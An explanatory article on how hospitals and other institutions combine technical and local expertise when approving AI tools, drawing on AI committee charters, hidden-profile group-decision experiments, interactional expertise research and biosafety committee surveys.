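# Combining technical and domain expertise when an institution approves an AI system for use

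## What deployment approval is and who grants it

Deployment approval is an institution's decision to let its people use a particular AI system for stated purposes and under stated conditions. Suppose a company offers a hospital a program that scans patients' records and warns nurses when someone may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Someone at the hospital has to decide whether to reject the program, approve it, or approve it with conditions, such as using it only on adult wards or reviewing it after six months.

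Setting the conditions of use is a large part of approving an AI tool. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for bringing AI measurements of heart disease into clinics, recommends that before a tool is used, the approving body define its intended use, the eligible patients, the prohibited uses, the data it depends on and the clinician responsible for it. The body should also decide what to monitor, how often to review the tool, where staff report incidents and how to handle vendor updates. A new software version, a new measuring device or a change in the patient population can invalidate the assumptions behind the approval, so the framework treats each as a reason to reassess.

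### Release, licence and local approval

By the time a hospital considers the sepsis program, the developer has usually decided to release it, judging the product and its market as a whole. A regulator may also have decided that the developer may sell it, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does in the United States for software that counts as a medical device. Neither the developer nor the regulator has looked at this hospital's patients, its staffing at night or the state of its records.

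The public evidence behind an FDA decision is often limited as well. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) cites an examination of 903 AI devices on the agency's list in August 2024. The public record included a clinical performance study for 505 of them. Of those studies, 41 were prospective and 12 were randomised. Developers may have run evaluations they never published, as Liu and Liu point out, but a hospital cannot consider results it has not seen.

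Some hospitals nonetheless accept the licence in place of local review. At UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, the AI committee does not necessarily review AI inside an FDA-approved device if the hospital cannot modify the model and others have already measured its performance well. Liao, Adelaine and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment*, give the example of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The exemption saves effort, but a hospital that cannot modify a model can still decline it or restrict its use, so being unable to modify it seems a weak reason to skip the review.

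The institution tends to bear responsibility in any case. As FDA commissioner, Robert Califf warned that health systems would end up "holding the bag on liability" when algorithms go wrong. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, a white paper by Parker, Economou and Silcox, quotes him and draws on a working group of six US health systems and interviews with others.

### Technical understanding and contextual authority

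Technical understanding is knowledge of how a product works, how its makers tested it and how it fails. Someone with this knowledge can read the sepsis program's test report and ask which hospitals supplied the data. They might also notice that the model uses antibiotic orders as an input, so some of its warnings will be about patients whose doctors already suspect an infection.

Contextual authority combines knowledge of a particular setting's people, workflow and risks with the power to decide what staff may use there. Different people often hold the knowledge and the power. For example, a night nurse knows how many alarms the ward's staff can answer but cannot approve or refuse an AI system, while the executive who signs the contract may never have worked a night on that ward.

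Parker and colleagues found that health systems differed in who had the final say. Some gave it to whoever was paying for the tool and treated the review as guidance. Others gave it to the review team, a larger governance group, or senior executives. Some review groups could veto a tool, while others could only raise concerns and suggest remedies. One therefore can't tell much about contextual authority from a list of a committee's members without also knowing which of them vote and whether anyone can overrule the vote. At Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, the pharmacy and the centre that manages bed capacity both send people to the AI committee. Under the *Clinical Intelligence Committee Charter*, they can advise but not vote.

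Patients mostly have no seat or vote in the approval process. The health systems that spoke to Parker and colleagues wanted patients' views but reported legal and logistical trouble in showing outsiders a full review. Liu and Liu conclude that a committee can establish that a deployment is permissible inside the institution, but that this does not make it justified to the people it affects. Their example is a system that reorders a queue of referrals, where accuracy figures cannot determine what "urgent" ought to mean.

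### Three ways of joining them

The most familiar arrangement is a single committee. *A Cloud-Based System for Automated AI Image Analysis and Reporting* describes a multi-site health system that put radiologists and IT staff on the same steering committee, under both the chair of radiology and the chief information officer. The two groups can question each other in meetings, and each has a superior with the power to act.

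An institution can also look for both kinds of knowledge in one person. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the surgical society SAGES, describes a Chief Health AI Officer who vets new models, looks after those already in use and may phase out those that underperform. Such an officer can combine a test report with knowledge of the wards without a meeting, but has no colleague there to catch a mistake. Committees often include people with both kinds of knowledge. At Michigan Medicine, several voting seats belong to informatics units in nursing, pathology and radiology, whose members work on clinical care and on software.

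The remaining arrangement is two successive sign-offs. At Michigan Medicine, the AI committee endorses a tool, and an owner who needs money or IT staff then takes the endorsement to other governing bodies. If the first group of reviewers only advises, executives can go ahead against its recommendation and ask it to find ways of reducing the risk, as Parker and colleagues describe. If the first group holds a veto, both groups must approve the tool. The first group's written record also matters, because the second group may see nothing else.

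### The approving bodies

**Formulary committees**, also called pharmacy and therapeutics committees, decide which drugs a hospital or health plan will use and on what terms. US hospital accreditors have required an active one since 1965. *ASHP Guidelines on the Pharmacy and Therapeutics Committee and the Formulary System* (Ciccarello, Billstein Leber and colleagues, 2021) suggests physicians, other prescribers, pharmacists, nurses and administrators as voting members. The committee can add a drug, reject it or restrict its use. Specialist panels advise it, and the leaders of the medical staff give final approval to its policies. Federal regulations (eCFR) set membership rules for Medicare Advantage plans, which are private insurance plans within the US programme for older and disabled people. Most committee members must be practising physicians or pharmacists, and at least one of each must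 be independent of the plan and of drug makers. The committee must also include a physician and a pharmacist who are experts in caring for elderly or disabled people.

**Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs)** review research with genetically modified or hazardous biological material. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of that research, requires them at the institutions its rules cover. Under current NIH guidelines, an IBC has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It assesses the level of containment an experiment needs, the laboratory's facilities and the training of its staff. Some covered experiments cannot start without prior approval. For trials that transfer genes into people, approval must come from the trial site. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to widen the committees' remit to biohazards generally; the comment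 period closed in October 2026.

**Human-research review boards**, which US law calls institutional review boards, approve studies on people. The US health department's copy of the federal rule, *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), requires at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. The board can approve a study, require changes or turn it down, and it can later suspend a study that causes unexpected serious harm. The institution's officials may refuse a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that it has not. The board may invite outside experts, but they may not vote.

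**Animal-research committees** do the same for experiments on animals. The regulation in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)* requires a chair and at least two other members. One member must be a veterinarian who has training or experience in laboratory animal medicine and is responsible for the facility's animal programme, which combines expertise and local authority in one person. Another must come from outside the facility. The committee can approve, require changes, withhold approval or suspend work, and here too officials cannot override a refusal. Members also inspect the animal facilities at least every six months, so they learn things about the site that are not in the applications.

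These research committees can let fewer people decide routine cases, but only the full committee can refuse approval. A single reviewer on a human-research board may approve a minimal-risk study but not disapprove it. The designated member of an animal committee may approve a proposal, ask for changes or send it to the full committee. Institutional biosafety committees (IBCs) have not had this option, but the draft policy would let one member or a subset approve some classes of experiment, according to NIH (2026).

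**AI committees** are standing bodies that review AI systems before an institution uses them. Their form varies widely. Parker and colleagues found governance teams of one to three people as well as broad committees that included lawyers, ethicists and finance staff. Michigan Medicine's committee has nine voting units. Six must be present for a vote, and an endorsement needs the support of every voting member present. The charter's options are "endorse" and "defer", so a single dissenter can hold a tool back, but the committee has no formal way to reject it. At UW Health, a central committee appoints a subcommittee for each application. By 2022, Liao and colleagues counted ten deployments, two retirements and one tool that reviewers stopped before use because it performed poorly. These figures come from people inside the system and do not show how many proposals were dropped earlier or whether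 the ten approvals were right.

### Fit

Fit is how well a system performs its task for the users, cases and procedures of one setting, rather than its average performance elsewhere. A simple calculation shows how much the two can differ.

An alert with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity fires for 80 of every 100 patients who have the condition and stays silent for 90 of every 100 who do not. Suppose two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients, and 10% of patients have the condition at one hospital and 1% at the other.

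| Per 1,000 patients | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 80 | 8 |
| Missed patients | 20 | 2 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| All alarms | 170 | 107 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 47% | about 7% |

The software is identical in both columns. Statisticians call the last row the positive predictive value, and it follows from three numbers:

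correct share = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the first hospital, a nurse who answers an alarm finds a sick patient about 47% of the time. At the second, staff answer about twelve false alarms for each true one. To reach 47% there without missing more patients, the alert could raise no more than 9 false alarms among 990 healthy patients, a specificity of about 99.1%.

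The test report gives the alert's sensitivity and specificity, and the hospital supplies the prevalence. Someone has to combine these numbers to see that most alerts will be false when the condition is rare. A data scientist with only the report sees a respectable alert, and a ward manager who knows that the condition is rare has no particular reason to worry unless someone explains that 90% specificity means a false alert for about one in ten healthy patients.

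Even then, the hospital cannot decide from the arithmetic alone. 7% may be acceptable if an alarm takes a nurse one minute at the bedside and the condition kills quickly, but 47% may be too low if each alarm sends a patient for a scan. The hospital could also raise the score at which the alert fires, which would usually cut false alarms but miss more sick patients. Liu and Liu call a choice like this an "unclaimed decision" when nobody takes responsibility for justifying it to the public, and they list thresholds among their examples, along with purposes, populations and priorities.

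The example is also optimistic because it assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at a new site. They may change if local patients are less ill than those in the test or if staff record things differently. UW Health's principles therefore include validating a model on the health system's own live data and checking measures such as positive predictive value and alarm rate. A model can also stop meeting a hospital's needs later, even if nothing is wrong with the model. One UW Health hospital used a forecast of crowded days in its emergency department to decide when to call in an extra doctor. Average daily volumes then rose and the hospital increased its regular staffing, so it retired the forecast, which no longer informed any decision.

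### Predictive and general-purpose AI

The sepsis alert is predictive AI, meaning a model that gives a score or class for one defined outcome. A general-purpose AI system, usually built on a large language model, can do many tasks and has no single stated use. Staff might ask the same assistant to shorten a discharge letter, translate a leaflet and check a dose. It has no single sensitivity, because sensitivity measures how well a system detects one particular thing. Some products fall in between. A tool that drafts visit notes from recorded consultations may run on a general-purpose model, but the hospital buys it for one job and can test it on that job.

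Evidence for predictive AI comes in a fairly natural order. The developer's report shows how the model performed on other institutions' patients. Local evaluation tests the system on the institution's own cases or in its own workflow, often starting with old records whose outcomes the hospital already knows. Testing on old records produces a local version of the table above, but it cannot show whether the data will arrive on time in live use. A silent run, in which the model runs in the background and nobody acts on its alerts, can show this. Michigan Medicine's charter provides for a six-month silent run before the committee decides whether a new model may enter clinical work. Only a pilot with real users can show whether nurses respond to the alerts, and it is harder still to establish whether patients do better. According to Parker and colleagues, small governance teams sometimes rely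 on the developer's figures and leave local performance to a qualitative pilot or a later review.

With a general-purpose system, the approving body first has to decide what it is approving. Developers publish scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. These scores give some idea of general ability and can rule out a weak system, but the benchmarks don't include the hospital's documents or reflect its staff's habits. Clinicians can grade the system's answers to a sample of local tasks. The grades are good evidence of how that version handles those tasks as worded, but much weaker evidence of how it handles requests nobody thought to include. Monitoring has to cover changes in both the model and what people ask for.

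The system may also arrive without any request for approval. Parker and colleagues heard that health systems struggle to notice when a vendor adds AI options to software they already own, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a model inside a larger product can escape their committee's attention. A silent run is also less useful for a chat assistant. A sepsis model can score every patient automatically, with the scores hidden from staff, but a chat assistant produces nothing until someone types a request. Testers can try it on old cases, but only for the uses they have thought of, so the first good evidence of what staff will do with it comes from letting some of them use it.

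## Theory and group experiments on joining two kinds of knowledge

Some faults in an AI system can be found only by combining technical knowledge with local knowledge. Suppose the sepsis program treats a missing blood test as a normal result. Its developers know this but think it harmless, because nearly every result arrived within an hour at the hospitals where they tested it. Suppose also that this hospital's laboratory closes at ten in the evening and a van takes later samples across town. The night nurses know about the van but have had no reason to connect it with the software. The program will therefore underestimate the risk of sepsis in some patients who fall ill at night. Neither a developer rereading the test report nor a nurse watching the ward for another month would be likely to notice. The same kind of fault occurs when an alert appears accurate in test results but is mostly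 wrong where the condition is rare.

A single expert can find many of the faults in an AI system. A data scientist can notice that the developer tested the program on patients whose data was used to train it, and a nurse can notice that the alert appears on a screen nobody watches. Two separate reviews would catch both. The argument for a joint body therefore depends on how often finding a fault takes both kinds of knowledge, and on whether experts who meet tell each other what they know. Psychologists have studied the second question since the 1980s, and their early results were discouraging.

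### The hidden-profile experiments

A hidden profile is a decision task in which the group's combined facts favour one option, but the facts each member holds favour another. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, built one around three imaginary candidates for student body president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate and used other students' ratings to class each fact as positive, neutral or negative. Candidate A had eight positive facts, while B and C had four each. Each candidate had four negative facts, so A was the best choice for anyone who saw all the facts.

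The experimenters then formed groups of four. In 18 groups every member read all the facts. In 21 others, each member read a sheet that made B look best, although the four sheets together contained everything:

| Facts about the candidate | A, on one member's sheet | A, across the group | B, on one member's sheet | B, across the group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Positive | 2 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral | 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
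| Negative | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

Each member had a different pair of A's strengths, so the group could piece together all eight if everyone mentioned their two. A third set of groups had similar sheets, except that two members' sheets favoured B and two favoured C. The experimenters warned everyone that other members might have different information. Members read their sheets, recorded a private preference, handed the sheets back and talked until they agreed.

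Of the fully informed groups, 83% chose candidate A. Of the 38 groups with divided information that reached a decision, 18% chose A, compared with the 33% expected from picking a name at random. Discussion tended to strengthen the mistaken preference. In the groups whose sheets favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, 52 chose a candidate who had started with at least as many supporters as any other. The seven groups with divided information that chose A all happened to include at least two members who favoured A from the start.

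The students may simply have disagreed about what makes a good president. Even with all the facts, a third of them initially preferred B or C. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes addressed this by giving every fact a numerical rating and paying people for choosing the best option. Preferences became much more uniform, but the groups still found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

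Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. They found that groups facing a hidden profile were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than fully informed groups, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* (Sharika, Thaikkandi and Platt, 2024). *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in the same meta-analysis, the proportion of unshared information that a group mentioned correlated at 0.56 with the quality of its decision, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The share of discussion spent on unshared information correlated at only 0.25. Groups apparently gain more from mentioning every private fact than from discussing a few of them at length.

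Groups sometimes solve hidden profiles. Sharika and colleagues gave groups of three to six strangers one about hiring a university lecturer, and 23 of the 44 groups they analysed found the right candidate. The researchers had told participants that one candidate was the most suitable and that every attribute counted equally, which may have made the task easier. The median discussion lasted 9.3 minutes in the successful groups and 8.2 minutes in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

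### Why the vital fact goes missing

Stasser and Titus offer an explanation for part of the failure. A fact is more likely to come up when more members know it, because any of them can mention it. Suppose each member of a group of four mentions each fact they know with probability 0.5, independently of the others. A fact that all four know then comes up with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%, compared with 50% for a fact that only one member knows.

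A joint fault needs two such facts. For example, if the data scientist and the nurse each mention their vital fact with probability 0.5, independently, both facts surface in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of meetings. If each mentions it with probability 0.9, both surface in 81%. Raising only one of the two probabilities to 0.9 gives 45%, so a very forthcoming data scientist helps little if the nurse stays quiet. The independence assumption is probably too pessimistic for a good meeting, where a remark about missing blood tests might remind the nurse of the van.

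Sharing every fact may still not be enough for a group to choose well. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003), in *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, gave people individual information about job candidates and then a written record of a discussion in which every fact came out. This ruled out forgotten facts and pressure for early agreement as causes of a bad choice. Most people whose first set of facts had been misleading still missed the best candidate. In a second experiment, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt traced this to people giving more credit to new facts that fitted the preference they already had. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this bias would make almost half of all groups fail even if they exchanged everything.

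The arithmetic above therefore needs a third factor, the chance that someone who hears both facts sees what they mean together. If that chance is 50% and both facts come up in 81% of meetings, the committee finds the fault in only about 40% of all meetings.

Repetition makes the problem worse, because people tend to give more weight to a fact they have heard several times, a bias that *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* examines. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about the facts every member had, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

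### What helps

Some of the largest improvements come from having members exchange facts before they announce preferences. Nicholson and colleagues describe experiments by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt in which 40% of groups that discussed the candidates' attributes first solved the hidden profile, compared with 7% of groups that began with their preferences. In a related experiment, 28% of people who read invented preferences that they believed came from fellow members found the best option, compared with 61% of people who saw no preferences. The invented preferences made people less likely to find the best candidate even when one of the preferences was for that candidate. A committee could easily apply this by asking each member for relevant facts before anyone says whether to buy the product.

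Structured discussion also helps, at least with sharing information. *Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Across 13 of them, structure correlated at 0.41 with the amount of information shared. The structured groups had, for example, instructions to review all the information before deciding, or a format that made sure everyone took part. Cooperation had a stronger correlation, 0.57, but researchers usually measured it by asking members how cooperative the discussion had been, and people may remember a productive meeting as a cooperative one.

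Groups also share more information when they believe that the problem has an answer they can demonstrate. Stasser and Stewart (1992), in *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, tested this with a murder mystery, telling some groups that they had enough evidence to identify the culprit and others that they did not. Across five studies, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found a correlation of 0.45 between a demonstrable answer and information sharing. Approval decisions involve both questions with definite answers, such as how the program handles a missing test, and questions of judgement, such as how many false alarms the hospital should tolerate. It may help to settle the factual questions as a separate item before discussing whether the tool is worth having.

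Telling members which of them knows what also looks promising. Nicholson and colleagues list it among the few measures that have improved both the exchange of information and the final decision, though they do not give the size of the gain. Written disclosure has a more limited effect. If the developer had to state on a form how the program treats missing data, and ward staff had to state when test results arrive, both facts would be much more likely to come up. But Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's readers had a complete written record and mostly reached the wrong decision anyway, so a form is likely to work best if members read it before they take a position.

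The evidence is mixed on whether disagreement before the discussion helps. Stasser and Titus expected groups split between B and C to look harder at A, but only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% of the groups whose sheets all favoured B, a difference that could be due to chance. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports a later experiment with 135 groups of three, in which disagreement before the discussion improved decisions. This larger experiment is probably the better guide, since Stasser and Titus had only 17 split groups that reached a decision.

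Artificial disagreement has drawbacks. In an experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but they also reported more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues review, assigning each member a candidate to defend brought out more unshared facts but did not improve the choice. They also report that groups with a norm of critical thinking did better than groups with a norm of consensus. Michigan Medicine's rule that every voting member present must support an endorsement could protect a lone dissenter, but it could also give colleagues a reason to persuade that person to agree.

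Nicholson and colleagues tested a gentler method, in which groups imagined that their decision had turned out badly, explained why, and could then reconsider it. This improved both their exchange of information and their decisions. An AI committee might suppose that the sepsis program has missed a patient and ask each member how it could have happened. The nurse could then mention the van without having to oppose anyone.

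### Talking a field and practising it

Even when both facts are shared, someone has to understand them well enough to connect them. The sociologists Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, distinguish two levels of understanding. Contributory expertise is the ability to practise a field, such as building a model or nursing a patient. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about the field as its practitioners do and make sound technical judgements about it, without being able to do the work. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, not through reading alone.

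Collins spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space produced by events such as collisions between stars. He could not do their calculations or help build their instruments. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a test of whether he nonetheless understood the field. A physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them. Nine more physicists then read the answers and tried to say which were his. Seven couldn't tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

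The test was easier than it sounds. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the rules banned mathematical questions and that the organisers edited the answers to remove giveaways of style. It also tested only one person, who was unusually dedicated.

An argument between Collins and Barry Barish illustrates what this expertise is good for. Barish directed LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. He maintained that a 40-metre prototype had already reached the low noise level that the planned four-kilometre instruments needed, so the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a technique the larger instruments would need to get enough light. It had not, and Barish agreed that some noise might therefore appear only in the new configuration, although he regarded this as a hard engineering problem rather than a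 fundamental obstacle. An AI committee needs someone who can ask this sort of question about a developer's test and judge the answer.

In 2015 Collins repeated the game with eight new questions and more kinds of people. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. The table shows the scores of four gravitational-wave physicists and two social scientists with no special knowledge of the field.

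| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gravitational-wave physicists (3) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department (3) | 19 | 17 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work (2) | 17 | 19 |

Collins scored close to the specialists, while astronomers, who work in a neighbouring field, did little better than social scientists. The groups were tiny, but the astronomers' score is a useful warning for anyone choosing a committee's technical member, because a hospital's head of IT may know as little about how language models fail as an astronomer knows about gravitational-wave detectors.

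Interactional expertise also goes out of date. On one question, Collins was sure that the physicists had misunderstood the reason for building a detector underground. His own explanation had been correct a decade earlier, but he had missed the change. AI changes quickly enough that a committee member who learned about it a few years ago could make the same mistake just as confidently.

A committee member probably needs a modest version of interactional expertise in the other side's field. Collins and Evans think peer reviewers could not work without interactional expertise, and they extend the point to committee discussions. But Collins had been immersed in the physics for nearly a decade when he passed his first test, and a nurse who attends a monthly meeting will not get that far with machine learning. Collins and Evans suggest a more practical check for researchers who study a technical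 group: what kinds of question couldn't they answer, and do those gaps undermine the claims they want to make? By that standard, a nurse doesn't need to know how engineers train a model but does need to know what the program does when a result is missing. Someone on the committee or on call still needs contributory expertise to inspect the data or rerun a test.

The technical members also need to learn. Collins and Evans discuss government scientists who advised sheep farmers whose land was contaminated by fallout from Chernobyl. The farmers knew things about their sheep and hills that the scientists needed but, in Collins and Evans's view, the scientists had too little interactional expertise in sheep farming to take them in. A data scientist who has spent some nights on the ward is more likely to see why the van matters.

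### Status and deference

Deferring to a specialist is often sensible, because giving everyone an equal say can waste what the better judge knows. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* discusses experiments in which pairs of people made perceptual judgements together. Deciding jointly helped pairs whose members were similar in ability but hurt pairs whose members were very different in ability.

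Outsiders, however, are poor at recognising the better judge. In the right-hand column of Collins's table, the social scientists gave everyone nearly the same mark. Specialists also know things about each other. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber, whose earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves had lost credibility, published a paper that seemed to support them. Collins asked around and found that no one else had read it. He writes that, to an outsider, the paper looks like a possible Nobel-winning contribution. A hospital committee reading a vendor's impressive technical report may be in the same position as that outsider, and would do well to ask someone who knows how other specialists regard the vendor's work.

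Deferring to a senior manager is harder to defend, because seniority doesn't imply knowledge of blood tests or software. In the experiments on announced preferences, people were less likely to find the best option once they knew what others favoured. A chief executive who opens the meeting by praising the product may have the same effect. Those participants were of equal standing, so the experiments don't show how much more influence an executive would have. Observers have also seen deference in real formulary committees.

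Members also reward agreement. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, people thought a partner more competent when the partner mentioned facts that supported what they already preferred, and this approval led to more discussion of such facts. A nurse who keeps raising awkward details may therefore lose standing when her information matters most. If that lowers her chance of mentioning the van from 90% to 30%, while the data scientist's chance of mentioning the other fact stays at 90%, the chance that both facts surface drops from 81% to 27%.

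It seems better to choose whom to defer to on each question than to defer to one person on all of them. The data scientist should have the last word on how the program treats a missing result, and the nurse on when results arrive. Neither has special authority to decide how many false alarms are acceptable, but the manager may, and can speak after the others have given their facts.

### From student groups to standing committees

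Pooling knowledge is in several ways harder in the laboratory than in a committee. Stasser and Titus's students had to return their sheets and rely on memory, while committee members can usually consult the papers. Committee members can also tell roughly what a pharmacist or nurse knows from that person's role. Members of a standing committee get to know each other, which may matter. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found in *Group composition and decision making* that when each member held different clues to a crime, groups made up wholly or mostly of acquaintances were the most likely to name the right suspect. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same clues. A committee can also postpone a decision and ask for more evidence, which the experimental groups could not do.

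The experimenters also arranged the facts so that nearly everyone would start with the wrong answer. Nobody knows how often this happens in approval decisions. If the facts that every member knows already point to the right answer, a committee that discusses only those facts will still decide correctly, and a study of its minutes would overrate its discussions.

Other differences make the committee's task harder. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that diverse teams, which have the most to gain from sharing, tend to share less (similarity and sharing correlated at 0.22). Sharing correlated at 0.45 with ratings of how good a decision was, but at only 0.21 with objective results such as profits or simulation scores, so better discussion may improve outcomes on the ward by less than the hidden-profile studies suggest. A group choosing between candidates also gets some benefit from each extra fact,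 because five of A's strengths make a better case than two, whereas a committee gains almost nothing from learning only half of a joint fault.

The students in the experiments also did not have to work out which facts might be relevant, because every fact on their sheets was about a candidate. The night nurse has no such sheet, so she may not realize that the van matters. She will probably mention it only if someone who knows how the program treats missing results thinks to ask how long the blood tests take.

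## Surveys and inspections of biosafety committees

Biosafety committees have had to combine technical and local knowledge since 1976, when NIH first issued guidelines for research with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. Several surveys have recorded who sat on these committees, how often they met and how much they knew about the research at their own institutions, all of which affect whether members can combine the relevant facts in a meeting. Inspections are rarer because NIH does not routinely audit the committees, so most of the evidence comes from what committees report about themselves or agree to hand over.

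### The 1987 survey

By the mid-1980s, more scientists wanted to release genetically engineered organisms outdoors. The biosafety committees' main job had been to keep such organisms inside the laboratory. A committee of the House of Representatives asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, whether the biosafety committees could also judge releases.

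For *Role of Institutional Biosafety Committees* (1987), GAO sent a questionnaire to the chairs of all 312 committees registered with NIH and promised them confidentiality. It received 261 answers (84%), 205 from the public sector and 56 from companies. It also interviewed federal officials and checked the membership records that committees had filed with NIH. The answers probably represent registered committees well, but GAO estimated that only about half of the companies doing this research had registered one.

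Of the chairs, 116 (45%) thought it moderately or very important to have a member with a background in ecology, but only one committee had an ecologist. GAO classified members by occupation, so it may have missed relevant experience, such as a microbiologist's years of studying soil, though this is unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The gap was harmless for many committees, since a committee that never reviews a field trial can manage without an ecologist. About 70% of chairs saw little need to change their membership because they did not expect to review any releases. Thirty-eight chairs expected proposals for releases in the next two years or were unsure. Of these, 27 believed their committees already had the necessary expertise available, and most of the other 11 planned to change their membership.

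Federal officials at NIH, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Agricultural Research Service were less confident. They told GAO that the committees probably or definitely could not assess releases yet, and suggested adding ecologists or bringing in consultants. Some of the 27 confident chairs may have had good consultants in mind. Others may have been unable to tell what their committees were missing, since someone who knows how to modify a bacterium doesn't necessarily know what an ecologist would ask about it.

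Committee chairs and federal officials also seemed to expect each other to do the ecological assessments. Only 13 committees had reviewed proposed releases since 1980, 22 proposals in all. Seven of their chairs preferred to review a federal agency's completed assessment, and only two wanted their committees to make their own. But the federal officials expected the committees to assess each proposal before it reached an agency.

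The survey shows why expertise in a technology differs from expertise in the place where it is used. A geneticist can explain what a modified bacterium should do and how stable the modification is, but whether the bacterium survives in soil or spreads to other plants depends on the site. An ecologist knows how to investigate this, but may still need someone local to say what grows in the next field and where the rain drains, so a committee could recruit an ecologist and still know too little about the site.

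NIH's guidelines recommended that committees include laboratory technicians, who know how people handle samples from day to day. Only 24% of public-sector committees and 22% of private-sector ones covered all the recommended areas of expertise, mainly because they had no technicians. Yet 43% of public-sector chairs and 59% of private-sector chairs considered a technician's background at least moderately important.

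A well-chosen committee is of little use if its members don't meet. A quarter of the public-sector committees had held no full meetings about recombinant DNA research in the previous two years. Some probably had almost nothing to review, since 13% had received no proposals in the past year. But about a fifth of the public-sector chairs who answered a question on voting methods said they decided most proposals alone. In those committees, a fact that only one other member knew would have had little chance of coming up.

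### Members from outside the institution

At least 93% of committees in each sector had the two outside members that NIH's guidelines called for. GAO asked the chairs what these members contributed.

| Share of chairs who called the statement true of their committee | Public sector | Private sector |
|---|---:|---:|
| Outside members mention the community's concerns | 72% | 82% |
| They suggest worthwhile improvements to the review procedures | 67% | 81% |
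| They promote impartial review of colleagues' proposals | 65% | 82% |
| They sometimes raise scientific issues that other members would have missed | 42% | 63% |
| They have contributed very little to the review process | 44% | 32% |
| The committee spends too much time explaining technical issues to them | 23% | 35% |

Overall, 76% of chairs would have kept their outside members even if NIH no longer required them. But at least 16% of public-sector chairs must have agreed both that outside members mention the community's concerns and that these members contribute very little. Either those concerns rarely affected a review, or some chairs answered out of politeness.

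The scientific issues that outside members raised are the survey's best evidence that a mixed committee notices more. They are weaker evidence for the value of local knowledge, because outside members most often had a background in genetic engineering, and another geneticist might have noticed much of what they did. The chairs thought genetic engineering the least valuable background for an outside member. They most wanted someone from public health, but only about a quarter of committees had one.

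Committees could have made it easier for non-technical members to contribute by requiring researchers to write applications in terms those members could understand, but only 26% of public-sector committees and 36% of private ones did. A local resident who cannot follow an application is unlikely to see which local facts matter to it.

Later reports describe similar appointments. At the University of California, Davis, the "unaffiliated" members included a biosafety officer from Berkeley and an employee of a local biotechnology company, according to The UCSD Guardian's *Too much secrecy in biosafety oversight, report finds*. Such people can be independent of the university and good at judging its research, but they are less likely to know what worries its neighbours.

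### The Montana State release

In June 1987 Gary Strobel, a researcher at Montana State University, asked the EPA what approval he needed to test a genetically engineered bacterium against Dutch elm disease. An official told him he needed the agency's permission before he began. He applied on 15 June but released the bacterium into 14 elm trees on the campus three days later, without waiting for an answer. He did not write to the university's biosafety committee until 13 July. It later emerged that he had carried out similar experiments in four states, starting as early as 1983.

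An ecologist on the committee would have made no difference, because the committee did not know about the experiment. The university had officially set up the committee only in December 1986, after several years of recombinant DNA research there. The chair had written to every department asking about relevant projects, and Strobel had not replied. A survey of chairs can collect only what they know, and this chair, reporting what he knew, answered GAO's questionnaire by saying that he did not expect any release proposals in the next two years.

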